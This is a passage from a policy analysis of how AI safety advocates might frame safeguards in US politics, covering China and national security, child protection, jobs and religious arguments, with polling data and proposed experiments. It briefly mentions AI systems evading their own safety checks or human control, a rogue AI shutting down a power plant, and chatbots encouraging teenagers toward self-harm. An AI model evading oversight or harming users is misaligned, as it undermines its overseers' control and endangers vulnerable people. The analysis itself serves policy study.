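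None of these studies measured whether promising inspections wins back people persuaded by the China objection. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read the objection alone, the objection with a promise of an agreement, or the objection with a promise of an agreement verified by inspectors. If the third group were no more supportive than the second, the problem would be dislike of China or of treaties, which better inspections wouldn't solve.

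### What advocates gain and what they risk

The best argument for a national security framing is that it gives Republicans a reason to support safeguards without accepting that America should fall behind. In the 2024 poll that TIME reported, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Republicans were also more supportive than Democrats of export controls in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey. These results measure support for the policies and don't show whether a national security message would change it.

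The framing can also reach officials who control budgets and have the authority to act. Transformer names several people who brought concerns about advanced AI into government, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and later worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. An advocate who talks about stolen models and cyberattacks is describing problems that defense agencies already have staff to handle. Access to these agencies may matter more than a small change in public opinion.

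The main objection is that talk of a race can help start one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that an us-versus-them framing wins government support but also gives China a reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) develops the point by citing Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a race with China to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to do so if the story takes hold.

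*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar process in regulation, in which each country avoids binding limits in case they restrain it more than its rival. This weakens rules at home and makes international ones harder to negotiate. The paper cites scholars who think the same pressure has shaped Chinese policy. One of them, Angela Huyue Zhang, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. American opponents of regulation can then point to that leniency as proof that rules would put the United States at a disadvantage.

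This objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly expert interpretation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that participants in role-playing games were strongly tempted to treat AI as a race and neglect shared dangers. The games may only reflect what the players already believed about governments. China also has its own reasons to compete, and in 2017 it announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American speeches are only one influence on its decisions, and restrictions on its access to chips may well matter more.

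The risk also depends on what an advocate proposes. Calls to beat China to superintelligence give Beijing a direct reason to accelerate. Export controls can do the same, because they are visibly meant to hold China back. Testing American models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft threaten China much less. Protection from theft also weakens the race argument, since a company that pauses to test a model loses less ground if China can't steal it in the meantime.

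## Protection of children

Both parties strongly support rules that protect children from AI, but there is no direct evidence that concern for children makes people more likely to support testing frontier models for loss of control. Much of the polling comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a Virginia think tank that campaigns for such rules and against preemption. Its figures tend to be higher than those from neutral pollsters, probably partly because of how it words its questions.

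### Why the framing appeals to both parties

One reason is that the victims are identifiable, and people can understand their cases without a theory about future AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, an article about a September 2025 poll, names two teenagers who died by suicide. Adam Raine, 16, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, and Sewell Setzer, 14, had become attached to a chatbot. Legislators also hear such stories directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, told Deseret News (2026) that he had met several parents whose children had formed "deep attachments" to chatbots, and one parent whose child had been talked through suicide by a chatbot.

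Rules that protect children can also strengthen parents' authority, which makes such rules easier for people who distrust regulators to accept. A parental consent rule leaves the decision with the family, and a right to sue lets parents act without waiting for an agency.

Advocates cite social media more than any other precedent. The institute argues that Section 230, a law that shields social media companies from liability, let them harm a generation of young people. In Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, Adam Billen of the youth advocacy group Encode draws the lesson that families can't rely on technology companies to protect them voluntarily.

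Any of these reasons could explain why messages about children got similarly high scores in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking. Researchers haven't measured how much each reason matters.

### What people say about rules for children

In the September 2025 poll, YouGov asked 2,000 voting-age Americans four questions, three of which were agree/disagree items. About nine in ten agreed with each of the three proposals: prohibiting chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors, allowing families to sue if an AI product contributed to harm to their child, and giving AI companies a legal duty to act in users' best interests.

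The fourth question made respondents choose whether Congress should prioritize preventing state AI laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or passing guardrails against harm to children from AI. It gave addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide as examples of harm. Respondents chose the guardrails by 90% to 10%. The institute reads this as opposition to preemption, but the question sets company growth against child suicide, and someone who wants a single national AI law could easily choose the guardrails.

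The institute's earlier poll shows how much this matters. In June 2025, it asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* reports that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. In September, no more than four of the 2,000 respondents answered "no opinion" or "I don't know" to any question. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*, from the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, shows a similar contrast. It reports that 86% of voters preferred protecting children online to avoiding regulation for the sake of growth, but only 59% opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules.

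The institute published a later, larger survey in January 2026, using a different polling company. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports answers from almost 6,200 people in a national sample and in Michigan and five Republican-leaning states. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that the institute opposes preemption and say they tried to word every question neutrally. Nationally, about 80% of respondents wanted Congress to hold AI companies legally liable for harm to children.

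Toscano and Stone also ran a randomized experiment. Each respondent heard about a Republican or Democratic candidate who supported one of three policies: liability for harm to children, limits on state AI laws, or faster permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who supported liability, while Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions. This is good evidence that liability is the most popular of the three across parties, but weak evidence about how many votes would change, because people who already support a candidate tend to say "more likely", as Graham and Coppock showed.

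Parents may worry more about other issues than about children and technology. In the same survey, 39% of parents who were registered voters worried about how technology is changing childhood, compared with 51% who worried about their children's health and 50% about crime.

The best neutral comparison is a poll on social media. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (2026) surveyed 9,750 adults from May 26 to June 1 and offered "not sure" as an answer. It found that 56% supported a ban for under-16s, 21% opposed it and 23% were unsure. Support for parental consent was higher, at 85%.

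| Measure | Poll | All | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibit chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors | Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | About 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Put child guardrails ahead of blocking state AI laws | Same poll | 90% | 95% | 89% |
| Let families sue AI companies over harm to a child | Same poll | 90% | 95% | 88% |
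| Parental consent for minors' social media accounts | Pew Research Center, May–June 2026 | 85% | 83% | 89% |
| Age verification on social media | Same poll | 78% | 76% | 81% |
| Time limits for minors on social media | Same poll | 78% | 78% | 79% |
| Social media ban for under-16s | Same poll | 56% | 54% | 59% |

The neutral poll confirms that support crosses party lines but shows that it depends on the measure. Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats of all four social media rules, whereas in the Annenberg survey they were 22 points less likely than Democrats to say the government had done too little to regulate AI. That makes child protection one of the few areas where Republicans are at least as willing as Democrats to accept new rules for technology companies. The high support for parental consent fits the idea that people like rules that give parents control, but it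 may also be high because a consent rule is less strict than a ban.

### Whether the concern extends to frontier models

After reports that the White House was considering a formal safety review of new AI models, the Institute for Family Studies had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about the idea on May 7, 2026. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported it and 4% opposed it. Trump voters were more supportive than Harris voters (90% to 79%), probably because the question described a Trump administration proposal. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a formal review a month later, Democrats were 12 points more supportive than Republicans.

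In two further questions that didn't mention the White House, 88% of voters wanted AI systems evaluated for national security and 87% for their effects on the well-being of children and families. Trump and Harris voters were equally supportive. Voters therefore see child safety as something to test for. But the same people answered both questions, and nearly all said yes to each, so the result can't show whether thinking about children made anyone more supportive of security tests. Majorities also wanted evaluations for all 11 kinds of harm that the institute listed, which may mean that many people approve of testing for any harm a pollster names.

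Toscano and Stone's January survey is more informative, because respondents did distinguish between harms. They considered five cases in which a company might face major fines:

| What the AI system did | Support for penalties |
| --- | --- |
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
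| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

People therefore took a rogue AI about as seriously as a teenager's death, at least when each had already happened. But supporting a fine after a disaster is different from supporting tests beforehand, and equal percentages don't mean that one concern causes the other.

Concern for children can also lead to a different kind of testing. In *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, the institute's Cochrane (2026) used the May poll to urge Trump to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models for flattery and manipulation that could harm children, the elderly and other vulnerable people. A model could pass such a test and still be able to evade its developers' control, but an agency that already tests models for one danger could add tests for another more easily than Congress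 could create a testing program.

Campaigners have tried to connect child protection with catastrophic AI risk in state legislatures. In December 2025, more than 150 parents, some of them bereaved, asked New York's governor to sign the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier model safety. Their letter, on the website of the Tech Oversight Project (2025), gave three examples of a catastrophic failure: a model that encourages self-harm in minors, one that helps make bioweapons, and one that evades its own safety checks. The first example fits awkwardly, because the parents themselves described the bill as addressing extreme risks such as large-scale automated crime. The governor signed the bill a week later, but the letter's influence is unclear because the legislature had passed the bill in June and the governor negotiated changes to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act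 Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

Utah offers a closer comparison, because Fiefia sponsored both a frontier bill and a children's bill there in early 2026. The frontier bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (HB 286, Utah Legislature, 2026), would have required developers to publish both public safety and child protection plans. Its backers cited a survey in which 90% of Utah voters supported protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". That wording makes it impossible to tell which of the two goals voters were supporting. The children's bill covered companion chatbots, which simulate relationships. It required chatbots to remind minors every hour that they weren't talking to a person, and banned content promoting self-harm.

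Utah's HB 286 won unanimous support in a House committee. Then the White House told the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that HB 286 stalled while the chatbot bill cleared the House. Parents who had lost children pleaded for HB 286, but the House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns about states making rules on national security. The bill did not become law that session, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Including child protection in the bill didn't save it, and legislators could still pass a separate law for children. But White House pressure was the main obstacle, so the episode is weak evidence of what voters would have accepted.

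### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have measured whether concern about chatbots and children increases support for testing frontier models for loss of control. The closest is Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, but its safety option referred only to "people's safety against AI harms", which could mean protection from a harmful chatbot or from a global catastrophe.

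A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to read one of four texts:

1. a neutral description of AI;
2. an account of a chatbot harming a child;
3. the same account, plus an explanation that companies also decide for themselves whether their most powerful models are safe to release;
4. a direct argument about loss of control.

All participants would then say whether the government should require developers to test frontier models for the ability to evade human control. Comparing the second group's answers with the first's would show whether concern about children extends to loss of control without an explanation of the connection. The third group's answers would show whether advocates need to give that explanation, and the fourth group's would show whether raising loss of control directly works better.

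The question would need to mention a drawback of testing, such as a six-month delay to useful products, because support for testing is already so high that a text could hardly raise it. Researchers should also ask participants whether they think parental controls are enough to address the risks of AI, since the account of the child might strengthen that belief and reduce support for testing. The experiment would need several versions of each text. It would also need about 25,000 participants to detect a 5-point difference between parties in a text's effect.

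### Whether parental controls are enough

If the danger is teenagers' use of chatbots, better parental controls may look like a sufficient answer. Ambrose (2026) makes a version of this case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Ambrose warns against "moral panic" and argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans have worked poorly for social media. Ambrose instead recommends meaningful parental controls, transparency, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose also fears that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills before state legislatures could create a patchwork of rules that companies would struggle to follow.

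One reply is that parents often don't know what to control. The Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers' use of AI chatbots* summarizes a Pew survey in which 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of their parents thought they did. About four in ten parents had discussed chatbots with their child. This is a good argument against relying on parents to find and switch on a setting, but a weaker one against controls that companies turn on by default.

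A parent's settings have no effect on frontier risks, such as a model breaking out of a laboratory's test environment or a terrorist using one to design a weapon. Advocates who start with children have to make the argument about frontier risk separately, because the argument for protecting children doesn't imply it.

### When AI companies adopt the framing

AI companies can also present themselves as protectors of children, as OpenAI did in California. In 2025 its lobbyists and technology industry groups opposed a children's chatbot bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. OpenAI then proposed its own ballot measure, which largely reflected existing law, according to CalMatters (2026), while Common Sense Media proposed one with new bans on children's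 access to some AI systems.

In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) called the result the country's most comprehensive effort on youth AI safety. It would require companies to estimate users' ages, prevent emotional manipulation, give parents control and stop advertising to children. The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* relays a San Francisco Standard report that several people involved in the coalition promoting the measure hadn't known that OpenAI was funding it.

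Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, says an OpenAI co-founder put millions into an effort against state AI laws. A co-founder's spending doesn't prove the company's position. The firmest evidence is that OpenAI opposed one children's bill and then backed a measure it had negotiated itself.

Company support can still lead to protections. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a children's chatbot bill by three California legislators. But a company can support a children's law and look responsible while its most powerful models remain untested, or Congress could pass such a law in exchange for preemption. Both are risks for advocates of frontier testing, who can make them less likely by naming the specific measure they want. One example is the right of families to sue, which nine in ten people in the September 2025 poll wanted and which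 critics said OpenAI's ballot measure would restrict.

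## Jobs and wages

Politicians on the left and the populist right describe AI's threat to jobs in much the same way, as an attempt by very rich men to do without workers, but they disagree about what those workers should get. Voters for both parties prefer helping displaced workers to helping technology companies. Jobs also ranked first in Trippenbach and colleagues' comparison of framings. But few people act on their worry about jobs, and the largest set of message tests measured how well the jobs argument wins support for Democrats.

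### The left and right versions

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, gives the best-known labor-left version. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, a 2026 op-ed for Fox News, he argues that "AI oligarchs" want to replace workers in general, because machines don't take a salary, need a vacation or form a union. He compares the industry's promises to those companies made in the 1990s about free trade, which he blames for closing thousands of factories. In this version, workers lose out because they lack the power to claim a share of the gains.

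The remedies therefore transfer power and money. Sanders wants a shorter working week with no loss of pay, a guaranteed standard of living, and a moratorium on new data centers until strong safeguards exist. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by his Senate HELP Committee minority staff, also proposes taxing robots, having workers elect at least 45% of the directors of large corporations, and more than doubling union membership.

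Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, attacks the same companies but describes the loss differently. Hawley (2026), in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, calls work a vocation that supports a family and earns a person a role in society. "Work is about dignity, not just dollars," he writes. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks paying a man to do nothing would make his problem worse. He wants the government to find out what is happening in the job market and pay to help people adapt.

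Hawley sees job loss from AI as a threat to the country as well as to workers' incomes. In the Compact interview *We Must Bend AI to Serve the Good*, he said that people who lose productive work also lose the independence that citizens of a republic need. UnHerd (2025) reports his warning of a new caste system in which "tech barons" gain wealth and influence while machines displace truckers and cashiers.

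Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, makes a blunter case on his podcast. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Bannon responded by predicting mass unemployment, especially among people under 30, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). In AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, he says the "broligarchs", his name for the technology executives around Trump, "unite the populist left and right".

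The conservative activist Charlie Kirk responded to Amodei's warning less sympathetically. He wrote that elites had been smug about their economic security for decades, and that AI now endangered their jobs and their children's, while people who work with their hands would probably be spared. A blue-collar Republican who believes this may see a forecast of job losses mainly as bad news for Democrats.

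The two sides agree on some remedies. In June 2026 Hawley spoke at the convention of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers. According to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026), he endorsed a ban on replacing commercial drivers with self-driving trucks, rights for workers over AI in the workplace, and a bill to stop employers from dragging out talks on a union's first contract. Two prominent Democrats, Cory Booker and Ro Khanna, also spoke there and were well received.

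Sanders and Hawley disagree about life without a job. Sanders's proposal for a shorter work week is based on the idea that people would be better off working less if their pay didn't fall, and his guaranteed living standard would cover people with no work. Hawley thinks work provides something a payment can't replace. They also disagree about data centers, which Hawley would allow if companies supplied their own power and protected residents' bills and water.

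Hawley's premise has some support. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India. One in five workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. That share was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among blue-collar workers, so attachment to work extends beyond the people Hawley usually talks about. But a majority said they would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay.

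Hawley and Bannon are also unusual on the right. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Radical-right parties, which often draw support from workers exposed to automation, sided with mainstream conservatives in promoting AI, while the radical left most clearly favored restricting it. Parties in government were also more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after accounting for ideology. A Republican who attacks AI companies while his party holds the White House goes against both patterns. Hawley seems aware of this. *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, published by his office, quotes him telling Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and the party of the worker.

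### What voters for each party prefer

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 presentation, breaks down answers to several questions about AI and jobs by 2024 vote. Each row of the table gives support for the first option, then the second. The rest of each group was unsure or, on the question about new jobs, wanted no government intervention.

| First option, against second option | Harris voters | Trump voters |
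| --- | --- | --- |
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech profits, against incentives for companies to outcompete the world, even if that eliminates American jobs | 67% to 15% | 50% to 24% |
| Make tech companies pay for the jobs AI eliminates, against letting them profit as the market allows | 64% to 18% | 46% to 30% |
| Ensure new jobs for displaced workers, against giving people money directly | 57% to 21% | 51% to 13% |
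| Fund the help by taxing companies that profit most from AI, against taxing fortunes above $50 million | 47% to 33% | 50% to 20% |
| America is rigged for the elite, against mostly fair for everyone | 88% to 6% | 41% to 47% |

(The last question comes from a survey of 6,265 people in December 2025, the others from a survey of 6,594 on March 11, 2026.)

Trump voters preferred helping workers by two to one, although they narrowly rejected the idea that the country is rigged. An advocate can therefore make the case for displaced workers to Republicans without Sanders's and Hawley's shared story about an elite, and may do better that way. Both camps favored part of Hawley's view, and even Harris voters preferred new jobs to direct payments by a wide margin. But Hawley asks only for help in adapting in his op-ed, while the popular option was for the government to ensure that new jobs exist. Among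 Trump voters, 22% wanted the government neither to ensure new jobs nor to make direct payments, compared with 8% of Harris voters.

Blue Rose works for Democrats, and its wording favors the result it got. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objects that the first question presents helping workers and rewarding companies as a zero-sum choice. That criticism is fair, because people who want both had no accurate answer. The pro-company option also included an explicit concession that Americans would lose their jobs.

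In Politico's May 2026 poll, Trump's MAGA supporters split evenly between making AI safe and beating China. In the Blue Rose poll, Trump voters chose workers over outcompeting the world. Jobs may therefore be a better answer to the race argument than safety is, but the Blue Rose question didn't mention China, and naming a rival might have reduced support for the workers' side by several points.

### How a shared concern becomes a party's weapon

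Blue Rose also pooled in-survey experiments on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos from January 2025 to March 2026, and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. These experiments are stronger evidence of persuasion than a forced choice, but they measured support for a party rather than for rules on AI. The presentation doesn't include an average effect or the number of videos about AI.

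The subject alone may not explain the success. The sample script combines a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years with promises of a guaranteed new job, income protection of up to $250,000, health care without premiums and protection from losing one's home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Many voters might like those promises even if the script didn't mention AI. ITIF points out that the 75% figure has no credible empirical basis, and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation".

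Democratic campaigns have used Blue Rose's tests for other attacks. DCCC's *Republicans Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026* (2025), a memo from the party's House campaign committee, reports that the firm tested 63 messages about the Republican budget plan, drawing 19,636 responses. It recommends that Democrats use a message about health care and food assistance cuts "as far and wide as possible".

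Job losses are useful in such a campaign partly because voters in both parties agree about them. If Trump voters already want help for displaced workers, an ad about job losses can reach people who would ignore an ad about a more Democratic cause. The Blue Rose script ends with the claim that the other side works "for the bots". The ad may persuade someone to vote for a Democrat without making them care more about testing AI models.

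Republican politicians who face such ads have a reason to oppose the policies in them as Democratic. Their opposition then gives their voters a cue, and party cues are the main exception to Coppock's finding that messages move both parties in the same direction. A message could therefore help Democrats win seats while making a bipartisan law harder to pass. Blue Rose does not report testing whether its videos made Republicans less willing to support rules for AI, so the size of this risk is unknown. Advocates can reduce it by testing how messages affect support for a specific policy, and by having Republicans like Hawley deliver them.

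### Worry about one's own job

Democrats worry more than Republicans about AI's effect on their own work. In February–March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults how worried they were that they could lose their job or have their hours reduced because of AI. Among Democrats, 14% were very worried and 23% somewhat worried, compared with 7% and 14% of Republicans. These figures include people who don't work. Among those who do, about half of Democrats and three in ten Republicans were worried.

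Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports a smaller gap in a May 2026 Harris Poll, where 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages in the years to come. The question covers slower damage than job loss, which may be why more Republicans agreed. Age mattered about as much as party, with 42% of Gen Z and 33% of millennials expecting harm.

People in both parties are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs nationally than about its effect on their own. Half of Republicans told Annenberg in the summer that AI would harm employment nationally, more than twice the share who had worried about their own job a few months earlier. In the Blue Rose survey, 79% of respondents were concerned that young people would find fewer opportunities because of AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to it in the next year.

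Even that 56% looks too high. In the same survey, only 52% were concerned about a job loss in the family for any reason, including AI. Some people were apparently reacting to the mention of AI rather than judging a risk to their household. Sanders cites the 56% in an op-ed as evidence of public fear but leaves out the 52%.

### A test of jobs messages in three countries

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political speeches about AI and jobs make people more willing to act. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, after registering their plans in advance. Chance assigned each person to a control group or to one of three short speeches by an invented politician:

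- **Optimistic:** AI and automation will raise productivity and create jobs, and the government should promote them.
- **Pessimistic:** they will bring fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages while "tech tycoons" collect the benefits, and the government should protect workers.
- **Balanced:** either could happen, so the government should promote the technology and protect workers.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They could also choose one of three real Change.org petitions matching the speeches, or decline to sign any. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows the treatment effects in percentage points.

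| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition | Willing to sign, US only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) | +2.4 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech is the closest to what advocates would use. It clearly changed opinion and made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view, but it had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. For Americans, the margin of error on this last result is about 4 points, so a modest gain is possible. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because only the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness to sign.

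Although 43% of all participants said they would sign, only about 3% did so on the website, and the researchers couldn't link those signatures to the speeches. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy opinions had disappeared.

Battiston and colleagues found that the effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. That fits the idea of parallel persuasion, but the test was fairly weak. If the left, center and right groups were equal in size, the study could reliably detect a difference in the speech's effects between two of them only if it was roughly 8 points or more. The comparison also pools three countries and doesn't separate Republicans from Democrats. The fieldwork ended just before Trump's 2024 victory, well before the parties diverged on the pace of AI.

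Two groups did become more willing to sign a petition after the pessimistic speech, people over 65 by nearly 7 points and people not in employment, education or training by about 5. In both groups, the increase came from the pessimistic petition. The groups probably overlap, and few people in either have a job to lose. The researchers checked about a dozen groups, so these results need repeating, but they fit the evidence that people worry more about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves.

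### Why the worry seldom becomes political action

Worries about AI's effect on jobs compete with many other concerns. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance in the Blue Rose presentation, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Workers who fear for their own jobs often treat the threat as a personal problem. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, for example, assumed that it was up to them to retrain.

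They also have no obvious decision to protest against, since a graduate whom nobody hires may never learn whether AI was the reason. A data center, by contrast, has a known location and needs an official's vote. In Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000, the council approved a $6 billion data center after residents had spent hours questioning it. Voters then removed every incumbent councilor up for reelection, according to Hawley. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026).

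Whether voters have someone to blame for job losses may matter too. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research by Borwein and others in which candidates won less support by promising to protect workers from automation than from offshoring. Sanders's comparison of AI with free trade can be read as an attempt to give voters someone similar to blame. Blue Rose's video results suggest that this can work, at least when the ad also promises voters a lot.

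Unions could organize workers who are worried about AI, but they disagree about it. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that data centers accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction spending in July 2026. One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices to build data centers. Construction unions signed a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and have fought the kind of moratorium Sanders wants. The president of the American Federation of Teachers, which works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train educators, has said the union doesn't support a national moratorium, despite appearing at an event where Sanders unveiled a bill for one. The head of a union for office workers, by contrast, has called on labor to unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible.

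The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions, avoids choosing between these members by focusing on how employers use AI. It says it wants transparency, human oversight and a say for workers, and its president, Liz Shuler, rejects what she calls a "false choice" between American competitiveness and workers' rights. Its own polling, reported in *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, found that Democrats' and Republicans' support for these protections differed by only 3 to 6 points. Respondents also trusted unions more than either party to protect workers from AI. The federation has an interest in that finding, but if it is correct, unions would be valuable messengers for anyone trying to keep the issue from becoming partisan.

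Some AI safety groups have begun to work with labor groups. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, signed a labor-led letter on federal AI legislation after it was delivered. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces the letter.

### What AI has done to employment so far

Current evidence supports a warning about young workers but not a claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Sanders cites a 16% decline from the same group's earlier work. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reported that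 permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian youth hiring fell in jobs with little exposure to AI as well.

Layoff announcements are a poor substitute for such studies. Companies have cited AI when cutting tens of thousands of jobs, but Mills Rodrigo notes that employers use AI to justify cutting labor costs whether or not it can do the work.

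Forecasts are even less certain. Sanders's staff got their figure of nearly 100 million jobs lost over ten years by asking ChatGPT which tasks AI and automation could perform. They acknowledge in their report that this method has limitations and that nobody knows what will happen, but a campaign ad would probably omit that caveat. Small effects so far don't rule out the larger forecasts, because AI is improving quickly and companies are still learning to use it. An advocate can accurately tell voters that some young people already seem to be finding it harder to get hired, and that the heads of AI companies have predicted far greater losses. Those predictions need dates, since OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away" but softened his forecast in May 2026.

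## Human dignity and religious language

The dignity argument for AI safeguards is that people have a worth no machine can have, that some decisions therefore belong to people, and that trying to build a superior mind is a form of pride or idolatry. Churches have developed this argument furthest. Most Americans agree with several statements of the argument when they don't know who wrote them, but there is only weak evidence that it appeals especially to conservatives.

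### The argument

Christians usually base human worth on the belief that God made people in his own image. In June 2023 delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They declared that human value is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society" and predicted that AI would surpass human ability in some ways. These statements are consistent because the delegates do not base worth on ability, so no advance in AI can undermine their position. If worth did depend on ability, a capable enough machine would be worth more than a person, and a person with dementia would be worth less than a healthy one.

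They also wrote that only people are moral agents, responsible for how they develop and use technology. Pope Leo XIV gives a reason for this in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) about AI. OSV News (2026), a Catholic news agency, quotes him as writing that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and don't know from within what friendship or responsibility mean. It would follow that a machine might predict reoffending better than a judge, yet could never answer to a prisoner for a wrong prediction. People who don't believe in God can accept this part of the argument.

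The charge of idolatry is harder to put in secular terms. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes a Vatican document from January 2025 that calls it idolatry to substitute "an artifact of human making" for God. The document warns that AI could be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seem to, and calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity". The fault it describes is people's deference to something they built. That makes idolatry a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is, since a model can help someone make a weapon even if nobody worships it.

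Leo's own emphasis is different again. In Christianity Today's *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*, a Protestant writer who endorses the encyclical says its main warning is that people will become more like machines, rather than the reverse.

### What religious and conservative groups want done

These groups share a vocabulary but disagree about how fast AI should develop. In May 2025 the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent President Trump an open letter, which appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). They opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" and suggested an advisory council including people of faith. But they also wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, and wrote of the AI race, "There is no alternative. We must win." They didn't say what the country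 should do if winning required building the machines they opposed.

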